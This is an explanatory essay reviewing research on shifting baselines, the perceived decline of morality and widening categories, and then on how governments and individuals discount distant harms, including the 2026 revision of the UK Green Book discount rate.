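Effects varied widely between studies. In Italy, the youngest fishers named over 80 percent fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest, while other surveys found almost no difference between generations. The studies scored an average of 2.0 out of 5 for quality, and only about one in six gave a reason for its sample size. About four-fifths of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others who work directly with natural resources, so the review provides less evidence about the general public.

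Researchers who look for an age difference and don't find one may also leave the result unpublished. Soga and Gaston suspect this particularly in research on fisheries. In studies of natural resource depletion, most of which concern fisheries, older people had the higher baseline in 22 of 23 classifiable measures, compared with 24 of 31 for climate change. Unpublished studies are still unlikely to have reversed the overall direction. In total, older people had the higher baseline in 55 measures and younger people in 9. About 27 unpublished measures would have to show a higher baseline among younger people before the pattern became hard to distinguish from chance.

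However, old and young people can report different amounts of change without anybody being mistaken. Suppose a river has been declining steadily for a century, and a researcher asks a man of 75 and a woman of 25 how much it has changed in their lifetimes. He should report three times as much change as she does. Both correctly report ωL, but L is different for each of them. She is mistaken only if she thinks the river had not declined before she was born. Some of the studies asked about perceived change in this way instead of asking what people regard as normal, and Soga and Gaston acknowledge that this is less direct.

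In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) asked 330 people in Britain about ten bird species and compared their answers with long-term population data. Older people's answers matched the data significantly better than younger people's. Older people were also more likely to think that three declining species needed conservation action, so a shifted baseline may reduce concern as well as knowledge.

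Age may not be the main cause of the difference, though. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), the ability to recognise the birds by sight was more closely associated with understanding the trends than age was. Participants also compared the present with the year they were 18, so even the youngest were describing a time they had lived through. Some of them may have known little about birds at any date, which is a different problem from being born too late to have seen the earlier conditions.

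Pauly was worried about professionals, but a test with professionals found little sign of shifting baselines. Jones interviewed 44 people in England who manage or monitor bird populations or set targets for them, some as volunteers. They gave current, maximum and target numbers for six species on their local reserves. More and less experienced people did not give significantly different answers. A sample of 44 could easily miss a real difference, but the differences in this sample were so small that they would matter little in practice even if a larger study confirmed them. Jones concludes that shifting baselines may threaten conservation management less than people first thought.

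This doesn't refute what Pauly wrote about fisheries. British birdwatchers have counted birds systematically for decades, so a new warden can look up what used to live on a reserve. But early figures for fish stocks are often missing, so a young fisheries scientist may have only older colleagues' stories to go on.

### Whether older people remember a better past than there was

A rival explanation for the age differences is that older people misremember the past. Someone who recalls a river full of trout may be remembering the best summer of a happy childhood as a typical one. People appear to make a similar mistake when they say that morals have declined.

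Soga and Gaston doubt that memory illusions had a strong effect on their result, because almost all of the studies took place where the environment really was getting worse. But older people can exaggerate a real decline, and vote counting would not reveal this because it records only the direction of change. Most of the studies lacked the detailed records needed to check for exaggeration. Where researchers did have records, as in the Yorkshire village and the British bird survey, older people were closer to the truth.

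Memory can also lead older people to understate a decline, because people tend to believe the past resembled the present, a tendency for which Jones reviews evidence. People also absorb what others tell them into their own memories, so a whole village may come to share one person's version of the past.

Documents from the time rely less on distant memory, because their writers were mostly describing the current year. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia*, used Chinese official histories, local gazetteers and diaries that report droughts and floods in the Yellow River basin between 1470 and 1900. They used these reports to rate years on a five-step scale from severely dry to severely wet, and compared 208 of the ratings with estimates from tree rings. If the writers judged every year by one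 fixed standard, the ratings should agree best with tree-ring values scaled against the whole period, but if they judged by recent experience, agreement should improve when each value is scaled against a shorter span of years.

Agreement did improve, generally with spans of 20 to 40 years, roughly one human generation. When Song and colleagues divided the record into overlapping periods of two centuries, the best span averaged 33 years and increased the correlation by up to 20 percent. They also simulated a population that records its climate. The simulation reproduced the pattern when the simulated people judged each year against their own lifetimes, but not when they relied on a shared archive.

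The best span only slightly improved the rank correlation between the documents and the tree rings over the whole period, from 0.19 to 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Researchers who try many spans and pick the best will get some improvement by luck. The tree rings are also a rough guide to rainfall, with a correlation of only 0.35 with measured rainfall in the twentieth century. The simulation shows only that judging by one's own lifetime could produce the pattern, and Song and colleagues claim no more than that for it.

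If the writers gave equal weight to each of the past 33 years, their average lag was about 16 years, four times as long as the lag for weather posts on Twitter. A longer lag is plausible because people probably remember a great flood for longer than a cold week in March.

In another recent study, *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome* (2026), da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues asked about 200 adults in two rural communities in northeastern Brazil whether ten medicinal trees and other woody plants had become easier or harder to find since their childhood. Answers did not differ significantly by age, either near a degraded forest or near a protected one, although some of the older age groups could name more medicinal plants than the younger ones. The researchers did not count the plants, so they could not tell whether the answers were correct. The species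 also grow in small local orchards, which may have kept them familiar as the forest shrank.

In *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,018 people about Qunli New Town, a recently built district of Harbin in northeastern China, and the river beside it. They compared the answers with official figures. People who had known the area for longer knew more about it. Age had no significant effect of its own, so an older newcomer can have the same gap in knowledge as a young person. Someone who first knew the area ten years later than an otherwise similar person would typically get about a fifth fewer answers right about conditions before the development.

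Most respondents correctly judged how green space, water quality and the number of fish species had changed. They remembered dates less well, and 48 percent chose the wrong year for the start of a wetland's restoration. Respondents also generally tended to say that conditions had improved. Gao and colleagues regard this as personal amnesia in people who knew the area before 2009, when conditions began to recover, because those people had seen some of the earlier decline.

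Whether the river's fish seem to have recovered or declined depends on the starting date. The river had 79 species in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. Someone whose baseline is 2000 will correctly say that the number of species has nearly doubled, while someone who remembers the 1970s can also correctly say that it has fallen by almost a fifth.

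## When people see declines that are not there

In the Yorkshire village, bird counts showed that older residents remembered the past better than younger ones. Nobody has kept a similar count of kindness or honesty, yet most people say both have declined.

Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, gathered 177 survey items on whether other people's morality had changed, which 220,772 Americans had answered between 1949 and 2019. On 84 percent of the items, a majority said morality had declined. In 59 other countries, 354,120 people had answered 58 such items, and a majority reported decline on 86 percent of them.

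Mastroianni and Gilbert asked Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different dates, on a scale from 1 to 7. In one sample, 698 people gave average ratings of 4.91 for 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. In another, 347 people gave average ratings of 5.20 for the year they were born, 4.89 for the year they turned 20 and 4.28 for 2020. Both liberals and conservatives saw a decline, though conservatives saw a larger one. Older people reported more decline in total, but the decline per year was the same at every age. A real, steady decline would produce the same pattern, so these ratings can't show whether people are right.

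### Whether morality has declined

Mastroianni and Gilbert also looked for surveys about people's current conduct and experiences, and found 107 questions that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, with answers from about 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. Some asked whether respondents had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue, or had been mugged. Mastroianni told Nautilus that every year about 90 percent of people say they were treated with respect the day before. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 percent of the variance in answers.

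A shifting baseline could make answers look stable while conduct got worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert give the example of Los Angeles residents who call the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022, although there is far more of it in 2022. They reply that most of their questions concern specific acts, and that the meaning of "stranger" or "line" has hardly changed. This reply is good for questions about muggings but weaker for questions about respect, since people may come to expect less respect.

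The blogger Scott Alexander raises further objections in Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* Most of the questions about conduct cover only about 2000 to 2015. The one series from the 1960s covers fear of walking alone near home at night. The share of people who were afraid rose only from 34 to 37 percent, although the violent crime rate is now about two and a half times as high. Many people had moved to safer suburbs in the meantime. Alexander adds that violent crime has fallen since 1990, so here too, whether things got worse depends on the starting date.

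He also pointed to a question about whether other people can be trusted. The share who said yes fell by a third in some fifty years, from about 45 to 30 percent, but Mastroianni and Gilbert classed the change as negligible because the year explained only 0.8 percent of the variance. Alexander suspected that this statistic makes large changes look small, and he was right. If the share falls steadily and pollsters interview equal numbers each year, the variance between years is 0.15²/12, or about 0.0019. The variance among individual yes-or-no answers is much larger, about 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.234, because people disagree a great deal within any one year. The first figure is 0.8 percent of the second.

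But Mastroianni writes in his newsletter, Experimental History, that some of the indicators rose a little and others fell a little, with no overall direction. The trust question also measures what people believe about others, so a growing illusion of decline would lower reported trust even if nobody behaved any worse.

Alexander's main objection was that many people mean more by morality than kindness and honesty. Someone born in 1940 may have learned that it meant going to church, staying chaste until marriage and working hard. American church membership fell from 75 to 50 percent between 1940 and 2020, so by that person's standards morality really did decline. Mastroianni had already answered that people also report a decline when pollsters ask about kindness, honesty or respect, and that their usual examples of moral decline are disrespect and lying leaders. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open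 Thread 283*, Alexander said he was embarrassed to have missed this, and accepted that it settled most of the point for people alive today. But he thought the paper implied more than it had proved, and that even "kind" can change its meaning, as with the biblical Abraham, who fed every guest who came to his door but also kept slaves.

Another criticism concerns the claim that Americans have reported moral decline at the same rate since 1949. Just the Social Facts' *Bad to worse?* (2026) points out that the 177 items include more than 70 differently worded questions, and that Mastroianni and Gilbert's model ignores the differences. A change in the mix of questions could therefore hide a trend. When pollsters repeatedly asked how satisfied people were with the country's direction on morals and ethics, the answers became clearly more negative. Another repeated question, on whether moral values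 were getting better or worse, showed no clear trend. Americans may have grown gloomier, in which case a constant bias can't be the whole explanation.

Better evidence of an illusion comes from laboratory games in which players choose between cooperating and profiting at a partner's expense. Yuan and colleagues found that cooperation in such games rose by about 10 percentage points between 1956 and 2017. When Mastroianni and Gilbert offered people a bonus for estimating the change correctly, they guessed, on average, that cooperation had fallen by 10 points. The games are artificial, as Mastroianni admits, but they provide a record to compare with the guesses. Outside the laboratory, the surveys are reasonable evidence that everyday kindness has not declined steeply since 2000, but much weaker evidence about earlier decades.

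### Why the past looks better

Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two biases together make people see declines that are not there. People pay more attention to bad news about others, and the media supply plenty of it. Bad memories also lose their emotional force faster than good ones.

Suppose someone hears of five bad acts and three good ones every year, and that after twenty years the bad acts keep 40 percent of their force and the good ones 80 percent. This year's balance is 3 − 5, or −2. The year two decades ago felt just as bad at the time, but its balance is now 2.4 − 2, or +0.4, so the person sees a decline although nothing has changed.

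If this explanation is right, the illusion should weaken when people judge acquaintances, about whom they hear more good news. Participants did say that people in general had become worse between 2005 and 2020, by 0.15 points, but that the people they knew had become better, by 0.23 points. But people also tend to drop friends who start treating them badly, which would leave them with the ones who had improved.

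The illusion should also weaken for times before people were born, which they can't remember. Among 387 participants, the average rating was 5.05 for forty years before the participant's birth, 5.14 for twenty years before and 5.13 for the year of birth. It then fell to 4.96 for the year the participant turned 20 and 4.27 for 2021. Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024) describes a replication with 533 people that gave the same pattern. Participants seem to have assumed that little changed until they were born, as in generational amnesia.

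Alexander suggested instead that people absorb the moral standards of their childhood and judge other periods by them. If so, they should also give lower ratings to periods well before their birth. In both studies, people rated forty years before their birth about 0.09 points lower than twenty years before it, but neither difference was statistically significant. These results give his explanation little support, though Mastroianni and Gilbert don't claim to have proved theirs either.

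Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, tried to correct people's picture of the past. They asked 240 people in the United States and Britain to talk with an AI model and predict its moral verdicts. Half used a model trained only on text from before 1930, and half used a modern one, GPT-5.5. Beforehand, both groups thought that people a hundred years ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. In the group that used the older model, the gap between the ratings (present minus past) went from −0.80 points to +0.07, so the perceived decline disappeared. This group lowered its rating of the past from 5.49 to 4.66 and barely changed its rating of the present. In the other group, the gap hardly moved, from −0.61 to −0.54.

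The median session lasted 22 minutes, so the participants can't have had much basis for their earlier beliefs about the 1920s. But their new beliefs were not necessarily accurate. One verdict they had to predict was whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband could support her. They may have rated the past lower for failing to meet today's standards, which would be the same kind of judgment that Alexander attributes to people born in 1940.

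### Widening the category

People can also fail to notice that a problem is shrinking because they start to count milder cases. In the first study in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, this share then fell in steps to 40, 28, 16 and 6 percent. By the end, those students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at half did not change their standard.

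The same thing happened with more serious categories. In one study, 48 students judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was a threat. When the share of faces from the more threatening half of the range fell from 50 to 6 percent, students began to see threats in faces they had earlier judged harmless. In another, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and voted on 240 research proposals. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 percent, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a plan to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching. Dolan (2022) reports a similar effect in judgments of women's body weight, where seeing mostly thin bodies changed what people considered normal.

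Students who knew in advance that blue dots would become rarer still widened what they counted as blue. Others did the same even when told to be consistent and offered the chance of a $10 bonus, although the bonus weakened the effect. So a person may know that a problem is shrinking and still apply a looser definition to each new case.

In one dot study, Levari and colleagues reduced the share of blue dots gradually for some students and all at once for others. The effect was the same in both groups, so it doesn't depend on the change being slow. In another, they made blue dots more common, and students narrowed the category and stopped calling some of the purplish ones blue. People who judge this way would also underestimate a growing problem, because they would stop counting its milder cases. This is another reason to doubt that stable survey answers about respect mean stable behaviour.

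Rarity does not always have this effect. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, people who search for rare targets usually become more reluctant to report one, but the direction of the shift can depend on whether they are told after each case if they were right. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices diagnosed more fractures when fractures were rare and experts diagnosed fewer, but the statistical evidence for this difference was modest. People rarely find out whether a stranger's remark was hostile, so everyday judgments about society may be closer to those of the novices.

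Widening a category can be reasonable. For example, a school that has stopped its pupils from hitting each other might start counting insults as incidents. But it would be wrong to conclude from the number of incidents that the school is as violent as ever.

### Improvements that people miss

A 2015 YouGov poll found that most people think the world is getting worse, despite great progress against poverty, illiteracy and infant mortality. Levari and colleagues suggest that widening categories help explain this pessimism. The poll is weak evidence that people haven't noticed the progress. Someone may know that far fewer babies die than before and still think the world is getting worse because of wars or climate change. To show that people have missed an improvement, pollsters need to ask about the improvement itself.

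When pollsters asked about the treatment of particular groups, many Americans had noticed improvement. In the surveys that Mastroianni and Gilbert collected, 59 percent said that treatment of African Americans had improved, 51 percent said the same about people with physical disabilities, and 50 percent about gay people. The rise in cooperation is a clearer case of a missed improvement, since people thought cooperation had fallen. But few of them had ever watched the games used to measure it, whereas anyone could have followed the public arguments over gay rights.

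### How these findings fit with shifting baselines

Shifting baselines should make people underestimate change, but people in the morality surveys overestimated it. At least three explanations could account for both results, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | When things get worse | When nothing changes | When things improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are blind to slow change in either direction | They report too little decline | They report no change | They report too little improvement |
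| People are inclined to believe in decline | They report all of the decline or more | They report a decline | They miss the improvement or report a decline |
| General impressions differ from knowledge of specific quantities | They report decline in general, and roughly the right change in specifics | They report decline in general, and no change in specifics | They report decline in general, and improvement in specifics |

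The idea that people miss change in either direction fits the weather posts on Twitter and the dot experiments. It does not fit the morality surveys, in which people reported a decline. Even if they had widened their idea of bad behaviour enough to hide all progress, they would have seen no change.

A tendency to believe in decline fits the morality surveys and the guesses about cooperation. It fits less well with the villagers in Yorkshire who thought the birds had not changed, or with the residents of Harbin, who mostly said their surroundings had improved.

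The third explanation can account for people who say that morality has declined but that their own friends have become kinder. It doesn't explain the cooperation result, where people answered a specific question wrongly with money at stake. Their lack of direct experience may matter more than how specific the question was. A fisherman handles his own catch every day and gets used to smaller catches, but he knows about the honesty of strangers mostly from the news. To test this, researchers could ask the same people about quantities they deal with themselves and quantities they only hear about, including some that had risen, some that had fallen and some that had stayed level.

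### Slow trends that people were right to ignore

Writers who argue that people ignore slow harms usually support the claim with a list of ignored harms. They draw up the list in hindsight and leave out the slow trends that people ignored without coming to harm, since nobody has a reason to write about those trends. A false alarm becomes famous only if many people took it seriously, as they did the alarm over too many births.

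Mastroianni compares acting on a false alarm to turning on the sprinklers in a building that isn't on fire. In 2015, 76 percent of Americans agreed that their government should give high priority to "addressing the moral breakdown of the country". If there was no breakdown, any effort to address it would have been wasted.

How readily people should react depends on this cost. Imagine 1,000 towns where the water level in the wells seems to be slipping. In 50 of them the wells will run dry, at a cost of $20 million each, unless the council acts early. In the other 950 the level will recover without help. If acting costs *C*, the loss it would prevent is *H* and the probability that the decline is real is *p*, a council should act when

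pH > C, or p > C/H

So a council should act when the probability is above 10 percent if acting costs $2 million, or above 40 percent if it costs $8 million.

Now suppose the councils can follow one of two rules. Under a sensitive rule, they act on faint signs, so 45 of the 50 endangered towns and 95 of the 950 safe ones act. Under a strict rule, they wait for strong signs, so 25 endangered towns and 19 safe ones act. The table shows the total benefit of each rule compared with doing nothing.

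| Cost of acting, per town | Sensitive rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Gain of $620 million | Gain of $412 million |
| $8 million | Loss of $220 million | Gain of $148 million |

Under the sensitive rule, 96 more towns act, but only 20 of them, or 21 percent, are in danger. That share is enough to justify spending $2 million on each of the 96 towns, but not $8 million.

At $8 million, the strict rule is better, but 25 towns that follow it run dry. A historian who visited only those towns would find that they had all ignored the warning signs, and might well conclude that councils fail to notice slow harm. The historian would miss the 931 safe towns that rightly ignored the same signs. A critic of alarmism who visited only the 19 towns that had acted needlessly would be misled in the opposite direction.

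The example leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence. A council facing a slow decline can often measure the wells for a few more years before deciding, which it could not do in a flood. Waiting makes sense if the measurements are cheap and the council can still prevent most of the damage afterwards. It makes less sense if the ground above an emptying aquifer is already sinking, because refilling the aquifer may not raise the ground again.

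## How much weight a distant harm deserves

The councils deciding whether to protect their wells compared a cost today with a loss of $20 million, as if both fell in the same year. If the wells would instead run dry in fifty years, and a council reduces later losses by 1 percent a year, the $20 million counts as about $12 million today. Spending $2 million on early action then makes sense when the chance of a real decline is above 16 percent. At 3 percent a year, the loss counts as $4.6 million, and the chance has to be above 44 percent.

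A council that does nothing about a 30 percent chance is therefore neglecting the future under one discount rate and acting sensibly under the other, so a critic who says it gives the future too little weight has to name a rate. Small differences in the rate matter more as the harm gets further away, because a harm *t* years off is divided by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the annual discount rate. A loss of $1 trillion in 100 years counts today as about $370 billion at 1 percent, $52 billion at 3 percent and $7.6 billion at 5 percent.

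### The Ramsey rule

Economists often build the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which a public decision reduces the value of future costs and benefits, from a short formula:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the social discount rate and g is the yearly growth in what an average person consumes. η describes how quickly extra money becomes less useful as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much. δ is pure time preference, or giving a benefit or harm less weight only because it comes later.

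The rule goes back to the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, who wanted to know how much of its income a nation should save. A saved dollar earns interest, so the nation gains by delaying spending as long as the larger sum does more good later than the dollar would do now. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he showed that under the best plan the usefulness of an extra dollar falls each year by the interest rate minus δ. Growth makes that usefulness fall by ηg a year. Setting the two rates of decline equal gives an interest rate of δ + ηg.

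Most of a discount rate can come from growth. If δ is zero, η is 1 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, a dollar in 100 years counts for 14 cents, not out of disregard for the people who receive it but because they will be about seven times as rich. This reasoning applies to money, though, and a broken leg hurts a rich person as much as a poor one. Ramsey warned readers not to confuse discounting money with discounting well-being. The growth term can also turn negative. If a harm made people steadily poorer, their later losses would count for more than the same losses today.

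Uncertainty is another reason to discount that has nothing to do with impatience. A harm may never happen, so a planner should multiply it by its probability, as the councils did. The planner may also be unsure how fast the economy will grow, and therefore which discount rate is right. Suppose that 1 percent and 5 percent are equally likely to be right. The trillion-dollar loss then counts as the average of $370 billion and $7.6 billion, or about $189 billion, which is what a single rate of 1.7 percent would give. For a loss only ten years away, the equivalent single rate is 2.8 percent. This rate falls with distance because, over a long period, nearly all of the average comes from the 1 percent case.

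A distant harm may also deserve less weight because there may be nobody left to suffer it. With a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving the next century, and with a 1 percent chance each year, 37 percent. Discounting for this risk takes off a fixed percentage every year, as pure time preference does, but the percentage is an estimate of fact, which a planner can revise if the evidence changes.

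### The case against pure time preference

Ramsey left δ out of his main calculation. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination", but he did not argue the point at length. The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit did in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992).

One argument for giving distant harms full weight is that how bad an injury is depends on what it does to the person who suffers it. Parfit gives the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. The cut is as deep and as painful as it would have been the next day.

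Hardly anyone believes that an injury matters 1 percent less for every mile between the victim and the person who caused it. If distance in space does not matter in itself, people who think that distance in time matters need to explain why.

Later harms often seem to matter less. Cowen and Parfit reply that the good reasons for discounting them, such as greater wealth in the future or a lower probability of harm, are only loosely correlated with time. A planner can account for each of these reasons directly. A planner who does this and then discounts by another percent a year is either counting something twice or treating the date itself as a reason. If the date is not a reason, δ, the discount rate for time alone, should be zero.

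Discounting harms merely because they are in the future looks strange once the discount compounds. At an annual discount rate (δ) of 1 percent, one death today outweighs 144 deaths 500 years from now, and at 5 percent it outweighs about 39 billion. To illustrate the problem, Cowen and Parfit ask readers to imagine learning at 21 that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert.

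Discounting future deaths looks less absurd at a low rate. At 0.5 percent a year, a death in 100 years still counts for 61 percent of a death today. The comparison with distance in space is also open to challenge, because most people favour victims they have close ties to, and many of the people they are closest to are alive now.

### Special ties, sacrifice and democracy

In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen reports broad agreement among moral philosophers that δ should be zero, but suggests that they may have overlooked agent-relative reasons, which depend on who is acting. A father has a reason to feed his own daughter that a stranger lacks, even though her hunger is no worse than another child's. Similarly, people alive today may have stronger reasons to help their children than to help descendants ten generations away.

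Mogensen answers two objections Parfit raised against this idea, one of which is that special ties give no reason to discount grave harms. A mother may spend more on her son's birthday than on a stranger's, but she may not poison the stranger's well to save her son some money. This objection is important here because causing pollution or extinction is more like poisoning the well than like spending less on a stranger's birthday.

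Parfit also objected that special ties could not justify a constant discount rate. At 1 percent a year, a person born 1,000 years from now would count about 1/21,000 as much as a person alive today. Few people would defend a ratio like that even for strangers on another continent, for whom they feel little. Kinship might justify a discount that grows over the first few generations and then levels off.

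Another defence of pure time preference appeals to the sacrifices that a zero rate can demand. Under Ramsey's rule, which uses a zero rate, the amount saved multiplied by the usefulness of an extra pound spent should equal the gap between the best attainable level of well-being and the present one. In his example, a family with £500 a year should save £300 and live on £200. At that level of spending, its well-being is 3 out of a possible 8, and an extra pound spent would add about one-sixtieth of a point. Multiplying 300 by one-sixtieth gives 5, which is the gap. Ramsey admitted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

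He also listed what his assumptions left out. Population growth was a reason to save even more. Inventions could create new wants, but they could also make later generations richer without any saving. Wars or earthquakes might destroy what a nation had saved.

It isn't clear that δ is the right cure. In a simplified economy where all income comes from capital with a constant return *r*, the best share of income to save is

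(1 − δ/r)/η

With a return of 3 percent and η at 1.25, the share is 80 percent when δ is zero and 67 percent when δ is 0.5 percent. Raising η to 2 while leaving δ at zero lowers it to 50 percent. A higher η reflects the view that the poor present should not give up so much for a rich future, which seems closer to what troubles people about Ramsey's result.

Cowen and Parfit argued that there may be a limit to how much any generation must give up, but that this limit doesn't make later people's suffering less important. If a small sacrifice would prevent a large distant harm, someone who accepts such a limit must still make it, while someone who discounts future harms steeply may let the harm happen.

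The democratic defence of discounting is that a government should follow its citizens' preferences, including their impatience. In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) describe two main approaches to setting the discount rate, one based on market prices and the other on ethics. Market interest rates reflect how people save and borrow, so they appeal to those who don't trust officials to apply moral theories. But the people who will live with a distant harm cannot yet trade in these markets or vote. Cowen and Parfit add that even if democracy settles who makes the decision, voters can still ask what they ought to decide.

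People's private habits also don't show what they want from the state. Someone can spend freely at 25 and still want the government to look after the aquifer. Before 1928, Ramsey gave a talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society, in which he seemed to discount the distant future himself, contrary to his 1928 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023), the economist Ken-Ichi Akao explains the contradiction by saying that Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate in the talk and a public rate in the paper.

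### Official discount rates in 2026

British officials use HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) to weigh the costs and benefits of public projects. The Treasury updated the book's approach to discounting on 28 October 2026, and the University of York (2026) reports that the headline discount rate fell from 3.5 to 3 percent. The cut followed a review by the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), which shows what goes into each rate.

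| Part of the rate | Old value | Recommended value |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Growing wealth (ηg) | 1 × 2 = 2 percent | 1.25 × 1.5 = 1.875 percent |
| Rare economic disasters | None | −0.5 percent |
| Adjustment after comparison with bond yields, a survey and foreign guidance | None | +0.125 percent |
| Risk | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| Total | 3.5 percent | 3 percent |

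The risk term previously covered catastrophe, individual mortality and obsolescence, with no breakdown between them. Freeman and Groom keep the 1 percent but justify it on the grounds that most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well, and extra benefits are worth less then.

Pure time preference is a small part of the official discount rate. Alone, it would reduce the weight given to a harm 100 years away by 39 percent, while the term for growing wealth would reduce it by 84 percent. A critic who thinks the rate is too high should therefore examine the growth forecast as well as the ethics of discounting.

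Freeman and Groom relied partly on expert opinion in keeping δ at 0.5 percent, because good estimates of what the public wants are scarce. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* had earlier given a plausible range of 0 to 1 percent. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, argues for zero in *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting*, on the grounds that any higher value favours present generations in a way that is hard to justify morally. For projects that affect several generations, Freeman and Groom recommend publishing the undiscounted costs and benefits for each period, so that people can debate fairness separately.

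The British rates are also lower for more distant years. Under the old schedule, HM Treasury used 3.5 percent for the first 30 years, 3 percent for years 31 to 75, 2.5 percent for years 76 to 125, and lower rates after that. Freeman and Groom recommended 3, 2.5 and 2.25 percent for the same three periods. Using records of British consumption from 1830 to 2025, they found that ordinary ups and downs in growth could justify only a small decline. Most of the decline in their recommended rates came from the possibility that growth would settle at a permanently lower level.

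A loss of $1 trillion in 100 years counted as about $51 billion under the old schedule and counts as about $78 billion under the recommended one. Freeman and Groom proposed much lower rates, starting at 1.5 percent, for exceptional projects that protect society against disasters such as pandemics, because the benefits of these projects come when people are poorest. At those rates the loss counts as $339 billion, so the kind of harm a project prevents can change the figure more than the cut in the headline rate does. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York, and they will reassess the rate every five years.

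Freeman and Groom note that governments often reach different answers after careful study. In the United States, the Biden administration adopted a 2 percent discount rate for judging regulations in 2023. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to guidance from 2003, which uses 3 and 7 percent. The trillion-dollar loss counts as $138 billion at 2 percent and about $1.2 billion at 7 percent.

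None of these choices changes the future payment or harm itself. In September 2026, after the Treasury had announced the lower rate, a Conservative MP asked how it would affect the cost of Britain's 99-year agreement with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands. The minister replied that the payments had not changed and were still forecast at £101 million a year in today's money (UK Parliament, *Chagos Islands*, 2026). If Britain paid exactly that sum every year, Mauritius would receive the same money at either rate, but the total would be valued at about £2.8 billion at a constant 3.5 percent and £3.2 billion at 3 percent.

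### Putting things off

Official discount rates show how much weight governments think the future deserves. Individuals can give the future less weight than they themselves think it deserves, and the way they discount may explain how.

In exponential discounting, a person reduces a value by the same percentage for every extra year, so its weight after *t* years is 1/(1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the annual discount rate. In hyperbolic discounting, the percentage is high for the first years and falls for later ones. A common formula for the weight is 1/(1 + *kt*), where a larger *k* means more impatience.

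A hypothetical homeowner has a roof that needs a $1,000 repair. Whenever she does the work, it will prevent $1,600 of damage one year later. She discounts hyperbolically, with *k* equal to 1.

| Plan | Cost counts today as | Damage prevented counts today as | Her preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair now | $1,000 | $800 | Put it off |
| Repair next year | $500 | $533 | Do it |

She sincerely intends to repair the roof next year, but when next year comes, the first row applies again and she puts it off. After ten years, the ceiling is wet and she still hasn't done what she planned, which she can regret by her own standards.

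An exponential discounter would never reverse the decision merely because time had passed. Delaying both the cost and the benefit by a year reduces their present values by the same percentage, so whichever was larger stays larger. He repairs the roof now if his discount rate is below 60 percent. At a higher rate he doesn't repair it, and an outsider may think him foolish, but he isn't breaking a plan, because he never intended to repair it.

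Ramsey saw that the same problem could arise between generations. He wrote that if people discounted the first fifty years at a higher rate than later years, they would compare 2000 with 2050 at the lower rate, while people alive in 2000 would use the higher one. Britain's discount rates also fall for more distant years. An official today would compare 2060 with 2061 at the recommended 2.5 percent, while an official in 2060 would use 3 percent. This change need not be a mistake, because officials in 2060 will know how fast the economy has grown and, unlike the homeowner, may have good reason to change the plan.

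Hyperbolic discounting explains delay better than it explains indifference to the far future. A hyperbolic discounter who gives a harm one year away half its full weight still gives a harm 100 years away about 1 percent. An exponential discounter with the same first-year impatience would halve the weight every year, leaving practically nothing after 100 years. A hyperbolic discounter may therefore care about the next century and favour a carbon tax, but only if it starts next year rather than now.

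Ruggeri and colleagues tested 13,629 people in 61 countries on choices between money sooner and money later, using local currencies (*The globalizability of temporal discounting*, 2022). They found inconsistent choices everywhere, including extra weight on immediate rewards. People with lower incomes did not differ significantly from others, but economic inequality and wider financial conditions were clearly related to how a population chose.

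That relationship makes the choices harder to attribute to impatience. When prices are rising quickly or a promised payment is unreliable, it is sensible to take the money now. Participants were also choosing between sums they would receive themselves within a short time, so a preference for $500 today over $550 next year doesn't show whether someone thinks a child born in 2126 matters.

### What people say about future lives

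For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney surveyed about 3,000 American households and had people choose between a programme that would save lives now and one that would save more lives later. The median respondent valued saving one person today as much as saving six people 25 years from now or 45 people 100 years from now.

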